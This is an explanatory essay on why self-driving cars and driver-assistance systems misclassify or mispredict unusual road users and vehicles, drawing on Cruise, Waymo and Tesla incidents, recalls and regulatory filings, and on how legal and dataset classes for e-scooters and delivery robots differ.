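At Halloween in 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, invited employees' children to spend time around its parked cars in costume. Google said this gave its sensors and software extra practice at recognising children in unusual shapes.

A child in a cardboard robot costume is a good test of whether a system recognises a person as a person. The box may hide most of the body parts that Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian requires, and Volvo's system might miss the child for the same reason. Google published no results from its test with costumed children, and children standing around a parked car don't behave like children running between houses in the dark.

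Chris Urmson, who led the Google project, described a stranger encounter in a talk the same year. One of its cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. Urmson said the driver's handbook didn't explain what to do, but the car slowed down and drove safely. He chose the story to show his car at its best, and it is one event with no data, but it is a good example of a car coping with something its designers hadn't planned for. Even if the car had labelled her perfectly, it would have struggled to predict where she was going, so slowing down was the right response.

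Companies can now simulate unusual scenes instead of waiting to encounter them on the road. In February 2026 Waymo showed examples from a simulator that generates driving scenes, including one with a pedestrian in a tyrannosaurus costume. Engineers can use simulation to try the same costume in rain, at night or halfway across a junction. But they have to think of the costume first, and the simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder to recognise than a real person in the same costume.

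### The woman under the Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes, and published Exponent's analysis in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, although staying put would have been much safer for someone underneath.

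The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs, but after the impact it did not classify or track them, or her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Cruise paid for the analysis, but Exponent had the car's data and its findings were unfavourable to Cruise, so there is little reason to doubt them.

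A pair of legs sticking out from under a car looks very little like the pedestrians in most training images. Better training might help the software recognise them, but a record that something had gone underneath would have been enough, as it would have been for the cat that ran under a Waymo car. Uber's software had a related weakness, because it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been whenever it relabelled her.

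In November 2023 Cruise issued a safety recall for 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after collisions like this one. The fix works even if the car cannot identify what it has hit. A stationary taxi can block traffic or an ambulance, but that harm is small compared with dragging someone along the road.

### Which kind of failure?

None of these people was an undecided case. Herzberg was on foot beside her bicycle, so she was plainly a pedestrian, and "pedestrian" was on Uber's list. The software's wrong label was an ordinary detection error. The false assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings made it worse, as did the rule that discarded her tracking history.

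What went wrong in the case of Treviranus's friend depends on which version of the story is right. If the system failed to recognise her as a person, as Moura says, the failure was a detection error, or a missing class if the system's list of classes didn't include wheelchair users. If it recognised the wheelchair but expected it to move in the opposite direction, as Treviranus supposed, the failure was a false assumption about the class. The second version is more worrying, because adding "wheelchair user" to the list wouldn't have helped.

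The costumed child and the woman under the taxi are people by any definition, so failing to recognise them would be a detection error. The taxi's decision to pull over also depended on the assumption that it was safe to move after a collision of that type. Like Uber's rule about relabelled objects, this assumption was about events rather than a class, so checking the class list would not have revealed it.

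Mobility scooters, though, are an undecided case. Argoverse's definition of a pedestrian excludes anyone riding a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a mobility scooter is a vehicle, like a moped, or a walking aid, like a cane. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025), a study of how people with different mobility aids perceive pavement barriers, treats mobility scooters as one of its five main groups, alongside canes, walkers, and manual and motorised wheelchairs. Where people ride them doesn't settle the question, because they may do so on the pavement, in shops and along the edge of the road.

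The same study shows how much a list depends on its purpose. Its main groups leave out crutches, artificial limbs, white canes and service animals, which makes sense in a survey about pictures of pavements. White canes, for instance, are typically used by blind people, and participants had to look at images. A driver would want a different list, because a white cane or a guide dog is one of the best signs that someone can't see the car coming.

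The man on the scooter is a person, even if it is unclear whether he is a pedestrian. A specification could therefore require the car to avoid hitting people, whatever they are riding, and use "pedestrian" only in the rules that need it. This would remove the most dangerous consequence of not knowing whether he is a pedestrian, but the car would still need to know what he can do.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Starship delivery robot at the University of Pittsburgh. A doctoral student who uses a wheelchair reported that the robot, while waiting to cross the road, was blocking the ramp up to the pavement. Most pedestrians could have stepped onto the kerb beside it, but the student had to wait in the road among moving traffic. Starship paused the service in October 2019, days after starting it.

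## Why do ordinary vehicles in unusual arrangements cause crashes?

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco correctly identified an articulated bus but still ran into the back of it. Nine months later, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A longer class list would not have prevented these crashes, because "bus" and "truck" are on nearly every list. In these crashes the software mispredicted how a familiar vehicle would move, and in others it was wrong about why one had stopped.

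### The bus that bends

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. On 23 March 2023, one pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections, according to an excerpt of Cruise's account in The Brake Report, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and hit it at about 16 km/h, causing moderate damage to the car but no injuries, according to The Robot Report.

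Cruise described the cause in a defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software had to detect both sections of the bus at first, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. The software could then wrongly predict that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. In a statement quoted by Autoblog (2023), Cruise said the car had "recognized that the bus could bend" and so predicted the movement of two connected sections.

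Suppose a bus brakes gently from 20 km/h, losing 1.5 metres per second every second. It stops in 3.7 seconds and covers about 10 metres. A forecast that assumes a constant 20 km/h puts it about 20 metres ahead after the same time. A car relying on that forecast would place the back of the bus about 10 metres too far forward and treat occupied road as clear.

A simpler system might have done better here. If the software had treated the rear section as a plain box with a measured speed, it would have detected the box slowing. Narrower classes usually allow better assumptions, and "the rear follows the front" is a good one for articulated buses, which held true in this crash. The software's error was to assume that the front section, which the car could no longer see, was still moving as last forecast, and to give that forecast more weight than the rear section in plain view.

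Claims Journal (2023) reported that Cruise updated the software two days after the crash and then recalled it in 300 vehicles. In its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise stated that the scenario would not recur and had caused no other collisions. The company said the fault affected articulated vehicles generally, including tractor-trailers, so the repair was aimed at more than one model of bus. But a car can lose sight of many things that aren't articulated, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. Making the software check its forecasts against whatever the sensors could still detect would help in those cases too, but a better model of how buses bend would not.

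### A pickup pointing the wrong way

Waymo's crashes happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and wrongly driving straight on in a middle lane meant for left turns. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out partly into the lane on the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adding that the cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup and that nobody was injured. Neither car had a passenger.

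A towed vehicle normally swings into line behind whatever is pulling it. This one didn't because its rearmost axle was steered to one side. For a pickup towed backwards, that axle is the front one, with the steering wheels on it. When the tow truck drives straight, wheels that roll freely have to point straight ahead as well, so if someone has left the steering turned by an angle δ, the body settles at the angle δ to the road and stays there. The front axle then trails to one side by

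*L* sin δ,

where *L* is the distance from the towing point to that axle. With *L* at 3.6 metres and the steering turned by 20 degrees, the offset is 1.2 metres, enough to put a good part of the pickup in the next lane for as long as the journey lasts.

Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks for its software's wrong forecast, but did not say in the recall report what the software had forecast. Either of two common assumptions would have produced a dangerous forecast. The first is that a vehicle moves along the line it points in, forwards or backwards. Software using this assumption would predict that a pickup angled like this one, travelling at 36 km/h, would move sideways at 3.4 metres per second and leave the Waymo car's lane in about half a second. The second is that a towed vehicle straightens out behind the tow truck, which would also take it out of the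 lane. Either forecast would have given the car little reason to slow down.

The gap never opened, and the software had several seconds to detect this. A forecast that is wrong in the same direction every half second is strong evidence that an assumption behind it is false, even if the software can't identify which one. Uber's car had similar evidence about Elaine Herzberg, who kept moving across the road while the forecasts treated her as stationary.

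Waymo called the arrangement of vehicles "exceptionally rare", and the regulator's file gives no reason to doubt that. But the rarity of an encounter is not evidence of how well a car will handle it. If each car had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting such a pickup, the chance of two hits in a row would be one in a million. All 444 cars ran the same software, though, so if one made an error, the next was likely to make it too. When a human driver misjudges an odd load, the driver behind is a different person and may well have noticed what happened.

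Waymo installed an update between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. In the section of the form on how the repaired software differs from the old, it wrote only that a new release contained the remedy. An outsider can't tell whether the update deals specifically with pickups towed backwards with the steering turned, or makes the software rely less on any vehicle's heading when its movement disagrees. The second change would also help with a car skidding on ice or a trailer dragging sideways on a flat tyre.

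### An overturned lorry and parked fire engines

Driver-assistance systems have made similar mistakes at much higher speeds. In daylight on 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of an overturned white lorry lying across a motorway in southern Taiwan. The driver, who was unhurt, told police that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was switched on.

A lorry on its side shows approaching drivers a surface that they almost never see. A camera system trained mainly on the backs of lorries may give a white roof a low score for every class. Many driver-assistance systems of the time also discounted radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and drain covers all produce them and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous. The echo from a lorry lying in the lane could be discounted for the same reason. It is unclear from public accounts of the Taiwan crash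 which of these weaknesses was to blame, or whether both were.

A longer series of crashes involved parked emergency vehicles. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to avoid a fire engine parked at an earlier accident. The Tesla then had no moving vehicle ahead of it, so it sped up towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 50 km/h. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, his over-reliance on the system, and a system design that let him disengage from driving. By August 2021 NHTSA had identified 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using driver assistance hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares or cones.

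Tesla first responded with a September 2021 update intended to make cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark and slow down. This addressed only one case, since an overturned lorry or a broken-down van has no such lights. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks and warnings for inattentive drivers. Because this fix relies on the driver, it can help with any kind of obstacle, including ones nobody has thought of, but it leaves the software's assumptions unchanged and can't be used in a driverless taxi. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

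### When a bus stops for children

A school bus is like any other bus until it stops, turns on its flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law then requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The lights and arm are meant to leave no doubt about when this rule applies, since a child may be about to cross.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its whole left side, passing both the arm that keeps children from walking close in front of the bus and the stop arm. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) says a local television station broadcast the video. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around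 a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that there had very likely been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December for 3,067 vehicles. Its cars had a feature to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. After correctly stopping for a school bus, a car could classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

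So the car had identified the school bus correctly. The failure came from the assumption that any bus driver wants a car stopped nearby to move. This is usually true, and considerate drivers act on it when a bus is trying to pull out, but the driver of a school bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave.

According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. With the new predictions, a car sometimes concluded that it was in the way when it would not have done so before. The existing courtesy rule, harmless until then, became dangerous because engineers had changed a different part of the system, and inspecting the rule or the list of object classes would not have revealed the problem.

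Engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritised clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The fix seems to add an exception to a rule. It is the right exception and the most urgent one, but an ambulance loading a patient is also a stationary vehicle with priority, and the description of the fix doesn't cover it.

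### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had counted 23 illegal passings of school buses, some after the recall.

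NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video to reconstruct an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer questions from driverless cars. While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended arms, followed by another car.

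Six vehicles illegally passed the bus, and five of them had human drivers who did so without asking anyone. The sixth, a Waymo car, did better at first because it stopped and sent the key question to a person, but that person gave the wrong answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "no". The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "no" to either gives the same reply. An agent who couldn't make out the lights on a video feed might answer "no" to mean "not as far as I can see". That is speculation, but the design problem exists whatever the agent was thinking. If the car was unsure enough to ask, a mistaken "no" could put a child at risk, while a mistaken "yes" would have delayed the car by a minute or so.

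NHTSA had already recognised that the software might not be the only cause. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo the month before, it asked about the role of remote assistance and the criteria that the car or a human uses in deciding to proceed. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and how many times each vehicle had encountered one. The letter's definition of the behaviour under investigation covers more than passing a bus while its arm is out. It also includes passing a bus that is preparing to load passengers, for instance by starting to extend its arm, or one that is just finishing. A rule about lights and arms applies only at definite moments, but the safety concern behind it extends slightly before and after them.

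### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy from an earlier recall was adequate. The agency had found that most of the incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. It also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

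Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

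Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and the query came about 51 weeks later. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, a 51% share after the fix would mean the weekly rate fell by about four fifths, while an 85% share would mean it didn't fall at all. School holidays and changes in fleet size would shift these figures, but either share is consistent with what NHTSA has published.

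Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for more than two of them, and a citation depends on somebody recording the event and the police acting on it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, before and after the fix, would settle most of this. NHTSA asked for roughly these figures in December 2025.

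My reading would be different if every later incident had the same cause as the earlier ones.

### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand, and stopped when an officer signalled. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that had emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from the car news site AutoSpies, which summarised Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo to NHTSA that seems to describe the same event, although the public copy omits the day. According to that report, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. at 13 km/h, and one of the officers had directed the other car into the junction. Both cars needed towing, and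 the report lists no injuries.

The car failed to keep obeying the officer's signal once a lorry blocked its view of him. Categories played no part in this failure. The car evidently recognised the officer and understood the signal, because it obeyed at first. An instruction to stop remains in force until someone lifts it, even when the driver can no longer see the officer.

This is nearly the reverse of Cruise's mistake with the bus. Cruise's software kept relying on its forecast of how the partly hidden bus would move, even though the slowing rear section was evidence against it. Waymo's software stopped applying an officer's command that it should have kept. Neither "trust what you last saw" nor "trust only what you see now" is a safe general rule, because new observations can count against a forecast, but a command isn't a guess about the world, and an empty junction is no evidence that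 it has lapsed.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall and another that Waymo filed with it, about closed freeway lanes, each appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

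### One case or the assumption?

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan is optimistic about this way of learning. He argues that driving is a social activity, full of waves, nods and improvised arrangements, and that the cars will have to learn to handle these situations one at a time, "recall by recall", as people did when they learned to drive. He has a point about scale, since a repair reaches every car in the fleet, while one teenager's lesson doesn't help the next teenager. But human learners can generalize from a correction, so someone told off for driving round a school bus doesn't usually need a separate lesson for an ambulance.

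Koopman is much less patient in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June 2026. He says that Waymo had three problems, with school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, and that each time it made a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents. He asks what has changed to suggest that the next quick fix will work, and whether a move towards end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network does most of the job, has made faults harder to repair. Waymo's account of the school bus fault doesn't answer the second question, though it shows that a change in one component caused trouble in another.

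Koopman's pattern is real, but it combines two kinds of failure. Sometimes a fix doesn't repair the fault it was meant for, and sometimes it does but the same bad outcome happens for a different reason. On East Oltorf Street, the car had waited properly until a human sent it on, and the November update could have worked perfectly without preventing that. A count of incidents doesn't separate the two kinds, so the causes NHTSA has asked for matter more than the total.

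An engineer could test whether a repair corrected the underlying false assumption, before another incident occurs, by trying the software on scenes similar to the original case. For the towed pickup, a similar scene is a trailer travelling at an angle to its lane. For the school bus, it is an ambulance with its back doors open, and for the officer, a stop arm that a passing van hides for two seconds. If the software handles these scenes correctly, the repair probably corrected the assumption. In its reports on the pickup and the school buses, Waymo mentions evaluating or validating the updates but doesn't describe the scenes it used. Choosing similar scenes also requires knowing what the false assumption was, and in most of these cases a crash or a television report came before anyone had worked that out.

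## What happens when a new kind of road user appears?

Articulated buses and tow trucks were common long before engineers wrote class lists for automated cars, but rental e-scooters are newer. Bird put its first ones on the streets of Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. An e-scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian, travels about as fast as a cyclist and uses a motor. E-scooters are among the closest examples in ordinary traffic to Waismann's cases. People learned the word "e-scooter" quickly, but lawmakers had to decide whether to treat riders as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and countries made different choices.

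### Three legal answers

The European Union's approval rules for light vehicles, which became binding in January 2016, exclude any vehicle that has no seat or that balances itself. According to BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, this left a gap in regulation. Electric Empire, a group that campaigned for small electric vehicles, estimated that German households had at least 250,000 of them, mostly hoverboards, before the country regulated them.

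Germany filled the gap on 15 June 2019 with a new class, the *Elektrokleinstfahrzeug*, or small electric vehicle. The current definition, in Gesetze im Internet's *Verordnung über die Teilnahme von Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen am Straßenverkehr* (2019), covers electric motor vehicles with a handlebar and a design top speed above 6 and up to 20 km/h. They may weigh at most 55 kg and may have a seat only if they are self-balancing. Riders must be at least 14. Although German law treats an e-scooter as a motor vehicle, its rider must behave much like a cyclist, using cycle paths where there are any and obeying the same traffic lights.

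The new class also included Segways (Gib Acht im Verkehr, *Elektrokleinstfahrzeuge im Straßenverkehr*, 2019). A separate ordinance had covered Segways since 2009, so the same machines moved into a different legal class.

The German definition of small electric vehicles excludes the monowheel, a single motorised wheel with a footrest on each side. *Klassifizierung von unechten Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Schäler, 2025), a guide for patrol officers, explains that a monowheel needs registration like other motor vehicles but can't get it, because it lacks the seat that European rules require and the handlebar that German rules require. The German Road Safety Council (DVR, 2018) had supported excluding monowheels and hoverboards, arguing that they were for play. An automated car still has to predict where a monowheel will go if it meets one on the road.

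The government committed in 2019 to reviewing its ordinance, according to the reasons it filed in the European Commission's TRIS database (2025). One resulting change was tiny. According to a Bundestag paper, the lower speed limit went from "not less than" 6 km/h to "more than" 6. A more important change for automated driving is that new e-scooters now need indicators, although models approved before April 2026 can be sold without them until the end of the year. Riders without indicators must signal by hand, so automated cars in Germany will have to recognize both kinds of signal for years.

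Britain had no special class, so the general law on motor vehicles applied. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines a motor vehicle as "any mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads". The government guidance *Powered transporters* (2020) summarises how judges applied this definition to the Go-Ped, a petrol scooter, in 2000 and the City Bug, an electric one, in 2002. In 2011 Coates challenged his conviction for riding a Segway on the pavement. The Highway Act 1835 forbids riding or driving a carriage there, and the High Court held that a Segway was a carriage, either by analogy with bicycles or because it was a motor vehicle, which counts as a carriage by statute.

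Nobody drafting a law in 1835 had a self-balancing electric vehicle in mind. As with Hart's park rule, the question in the case was whether one particular rule covered a familiar object. The court may have found what "carriage" meant all along, but it gave two alternative reasons, which suggests that existing usage didn't settle the question by itself.

Riding a private e-scooter on British roads is illegal because owners can't currently insure one, according to the Metropolitan Police. *Labour to bring in new laws to tackle e-scooters across Britain* (Visavadia, 2026) nevertheless reports an estimate of more than a million on UK roads. Rental schemes are legal in trial areas. After a consultation, ministers raised the weight limit for trial e-scooters from 35 to 55 kilograms and dropped the condition that they must have no seat (*Rental e-scooter trials*). A sit-down model that counts as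 an e-scooter in a British trial would therefore fall outside the German class.

The UK's rental e-scooter trials started in July 2020 and were due to end in November 2021, but Road Safety GB's *Rental e-scooter trials extended to 2028* reports a fifth extension. The government had signalled that it would regulate e-scooters and delivery robots together, but the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, mentioned neither e-scooters nor delivery robots. Road Safety GB's *King’s Speech ‘leaves UK e-scooter industry in limbo once again’* (2026) reports that companies were frustrated by the omission.

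Queensland puts e-scooters and similar machines in their own class, "personal mobility devices". Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology advised the state to keep this class separate from bicycles because the two have different characteristics.

A camera can't see a scooter's rated power or its insurance, so these legal classes give a perception system little help with recognition. They do affect where a car might meet riders. A forecasting model built on the assumption that everyone obeys the law would predict e-scooters on German cycle paths and no private ones on British roads. The British prediction would be as dangerous as Uber's assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings.

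Dataset designers disagreed too: nuScenes labels such riders as a kind of pedestrian, while Argoverse 2 gives them a class of their own.

### A pedestrian's outline at a cyclist's speed

Suppose a woman on an e-scooter comes out from behind a parked van at 20 km/h, ten metres to the side of a robotaxi's path. She will reach that path in 1.8 seconds. If the software labels her a pedestrian and uses an average walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, it will predict that she arrives in 7.7 seconds, and the car may try to pass first. Tracking will correct the estimate after a few readings, but if those take half a second, more than a quarter of the available time is gone.

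Four years after Bird's launch, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) knew of no computer vision model that detected e-scooter riders. In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, they built one from two existing networks. YOLOv3, a standard detector, found the people in a picture, and MobileNetV2, trained on their new dataset, sorted them into riders and pedestrians. The sorting step was over 91% accurate, with precision and recall above 0.9, but the whole system found only about 75% of the riders in raw test pictures. Much of the difference is probably due to riders YOLOv3 missed, since MobileNetV2 could sort only the people YOLOv3 found.

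Riders who are partly hidden by traffic are even harder to detect. In *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) created a benchmark for detecting them and a method that improved on the best earlier one by 15.93%. They warned that e-scooters can reach 45 km/h, more than twice the German limit, and that a detector may miss a hidden rider or mistake her for a pedestrian. The benchmark compares detectors with each other and doesn't measure how often a car would react too late.

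More recent work studies how riders behave. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reconstructs encounters between vehicles and e-scooters as scenarios that engineers can vary, and builds on 2024 and 2025 papers about predicting riders' paths. Its scooters follow a social force model, which treats road users as if forces pulled them towards a goal and pushed them away from each other. The model still needs calibration against more public recordings before it can represent different kinds of rider. *MicroVision* (2026) adds an open dataset and benchmark detectors for small vehicles and vulnerable road users.

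Crash data doesn't show clearly which existing class fits e-scooter riders best. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) describes Karpinski and colleagues' analysis of American crashes, in which e-scooter riders resembled motorcyclists demographically but had collisions more like those of pedestrians, particularly at night and at junctions without signals. Classifying riders by crash pattern would therefore group them with pedestrians, while classifying them by speed would group them with cyclists.

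There is some evidence of the problem in a car already on sale. Zheng, who tested Tesla's supervised system daily in Queensland, lists mistaking e-scooter riders for pedestrians among its recurring faults, but he gives no count and doesn't describe how the car responded. None of the 64 events in the April 2026 copy of his public archive, White Box Autonomy's *First-hand Reports*, involves an e-scooter. The archive holds only a fraction of the events he and his colleagues recorded, so the others may include some that do.

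He may have noticed the mistake on the car's display, which shows the road users the software detects. Another of his entries describes an SUV shown without the trailer it was towing. If he did notice it on the display, the planner may still have had a good estimate of the rider's speed. The fault is plausible, given what a rider looks like, but Zheng's article doesn't show that a Tesla misjudged where a rider was going.

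### A robot on the crossing

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food and parcels along pavements. On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car without a passenger hit one in Los Angeles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), the car was turning right on a green light while the robot, which belonged to Serve Robotics, was crossing against a red hand signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the road the car was entering. The car began turning into the rightmost lane, and the robot set off again into its path.

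The Waymo robotaxi braked hard but hit the Serve delivery robot at 4 mph (about 6 km/h). A Waymo spokesperson said the software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). Serve said a remote supervisor had been in charge of the robot, as at every crossing. TechCrunch reported no damage to either machine, but Waymo told the regulator that both were damaged.

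The label "inanimate object" is accurate but not very useful, because it groups the robot with things like cardboard boxes, which stay where they are until something moves them. Waymo hasn't disclosed what its software predicted, but if the car expected the stationary robot to remain stationary, it relied on an assumption about inanimate objects that is false for robots. Federal regulators may not have had a suitable category either, since Waymo reported what the car had hit as "Other, see Narrative".

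People who might step out unexpectedly are usually also those a car must do almost anything to avoid hitting. A delivery robot can move unexpectedly too, but avoiding it matters less. It travels at roughly walking pace and can stop, reverse and start again without warning, so "pedestrian" is a fair guide to its movement. But a car with a lorry close behind shouldn't brake as hard for a delivery robot as for a child, and for that decision "inanimate object" is the better label. A separate class could combine a pedestrian's freedom of movement with a lower priority in an emergency.

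Comparing robots with pedestrians also has limits. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* lists a 2022 case in which a robot rolled through a crime scene police had taped off, where most people would have stopped. A robot can also hurt people without a car being involved. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone as Serve's and Coco's robots spread through the city. That summary is AI-generated, and the accompanying note wrongly calls the robots humanoid, so its details need checking elsewhere.

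### What adding a class takes

Before a company can add "e-scooter rider" to its list of object types, someone has to write a rule for the people who label its recordings. The rule must specify whether the bounding box includes the scooter, and how to label a woman pushing her scooter over a crossing, a man sitting on his, or a child on a scooter without a motor. Germany's legal definition won't work here because it depends on the scooter's design speed, which labellers can't see.

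The old recordings then need new labels. They already contain e-scooter riders, whom earlier labellers marked as pedestrians or cyclists or left unlabelled. If the company leaves this unchanged, it trains the network on contradictory examples. A classifier trained in the usual way learns to match the proportions in its labels. If 3,000 riders carry the old label "pedestrian" and 1,000 similar ones carry the new label, training pushes it towards giving "e-scooter rider" a probability of 25%, so it will go on classifying such riders as pedestrians. The labels on the test recordings need correcting too, or the company will count right answers as mistakes.

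Relabelling by hand is slow. The Waymo Open Dataset has 2.8 million lidar boxes around pedestrians, and a person checking one every five seconds would need about 3,900 hours, or roughly two working years. Software can shorten the job by picking out "pedestrians" who move faster than people usually run, but it will miss riders waiting at a red light.

The company also has to record enough new examples. nuScenes never had enough of people on personal mobility devices. The company can then retrain the whole detector or add a second network after it, as Apurv and colleagues did. Adding a second network leaves the detector unchanged, which saves a lot of checking, but any rider the detector misses will still be missed.

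After retraining a classifier to handle a new kind of road user, engineers must check that it hasn't got worse at recognizing the familiar ones. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a network on people with mobility aids, its score for other pedestrians fell. This check is harder when a class is rare. If a street has 1,000 pedestrians and 10 e-scooter riders, a classifier that finds nine of the riders but mistakes 5% of the pedestrians for riders will report 59 riders, 50 of whom are on foot. The same classifier would score very well on a test set with equal numbers of each.

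The forecasting software then needs recorded paths for the new class, and the planner needs rules about passing distance and priority, which vary by country. Releasing the new class also carries risks because it changes the input to the rest of the system, much as Waymo's new predictions disrupted its old rule about school buses.

No driving company seems to have published how long the whole process takes, but public dates suggest that it took outsiders years. nuScenes had a class for personal mobility devices by 2019, about two years after Bird's launch, and Apurv and colleagues published their detector in November 2021. Companies with their own cars on the road were probably faster, because they had the recordings and a commercial reason to hurry. Still, a rental firm can put hundreds of scooters on a city's streets overnight, while Waymo took about a month after its towed-pickup crashes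 to finish installing a fix that, as far as its report shows, involved no new class.

For some new road users, a separate class could do more harm than good. Several companies are developing robots that walk on two legs. Such a robot meets Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian, although it isn't a person. Treating it as a pedestrian does little harm, since the car only gives way to a machine now and then. A "walking robot" class that allowed the car to brake less hard would be risky, because the classifier could mistake a person for a robot, such as a child in a cardboard robot costume, and people will always greatly outnumber the robots. If one figure in 10,000 is a robot, and the classifier mistakes one person in 10,000 for a robot, about half of the "robots" it reports will be people.

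## Can the list be closed by limiting where the vehicle drives?

A company can keep its cars away from the places where new kinds of road users appear, instead of adding a class for each one. A car's operational design domain (ODD) already sets such limits. A robotaxi that keeps to mapped streets in one city, below a set speed and out of the snow, will meet far fewer kinds of object than a car that drives everywhere. If the limits were tight enough, perhaps engineers could list everything that might turn up.

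### Which parts of an ODD concern objects?

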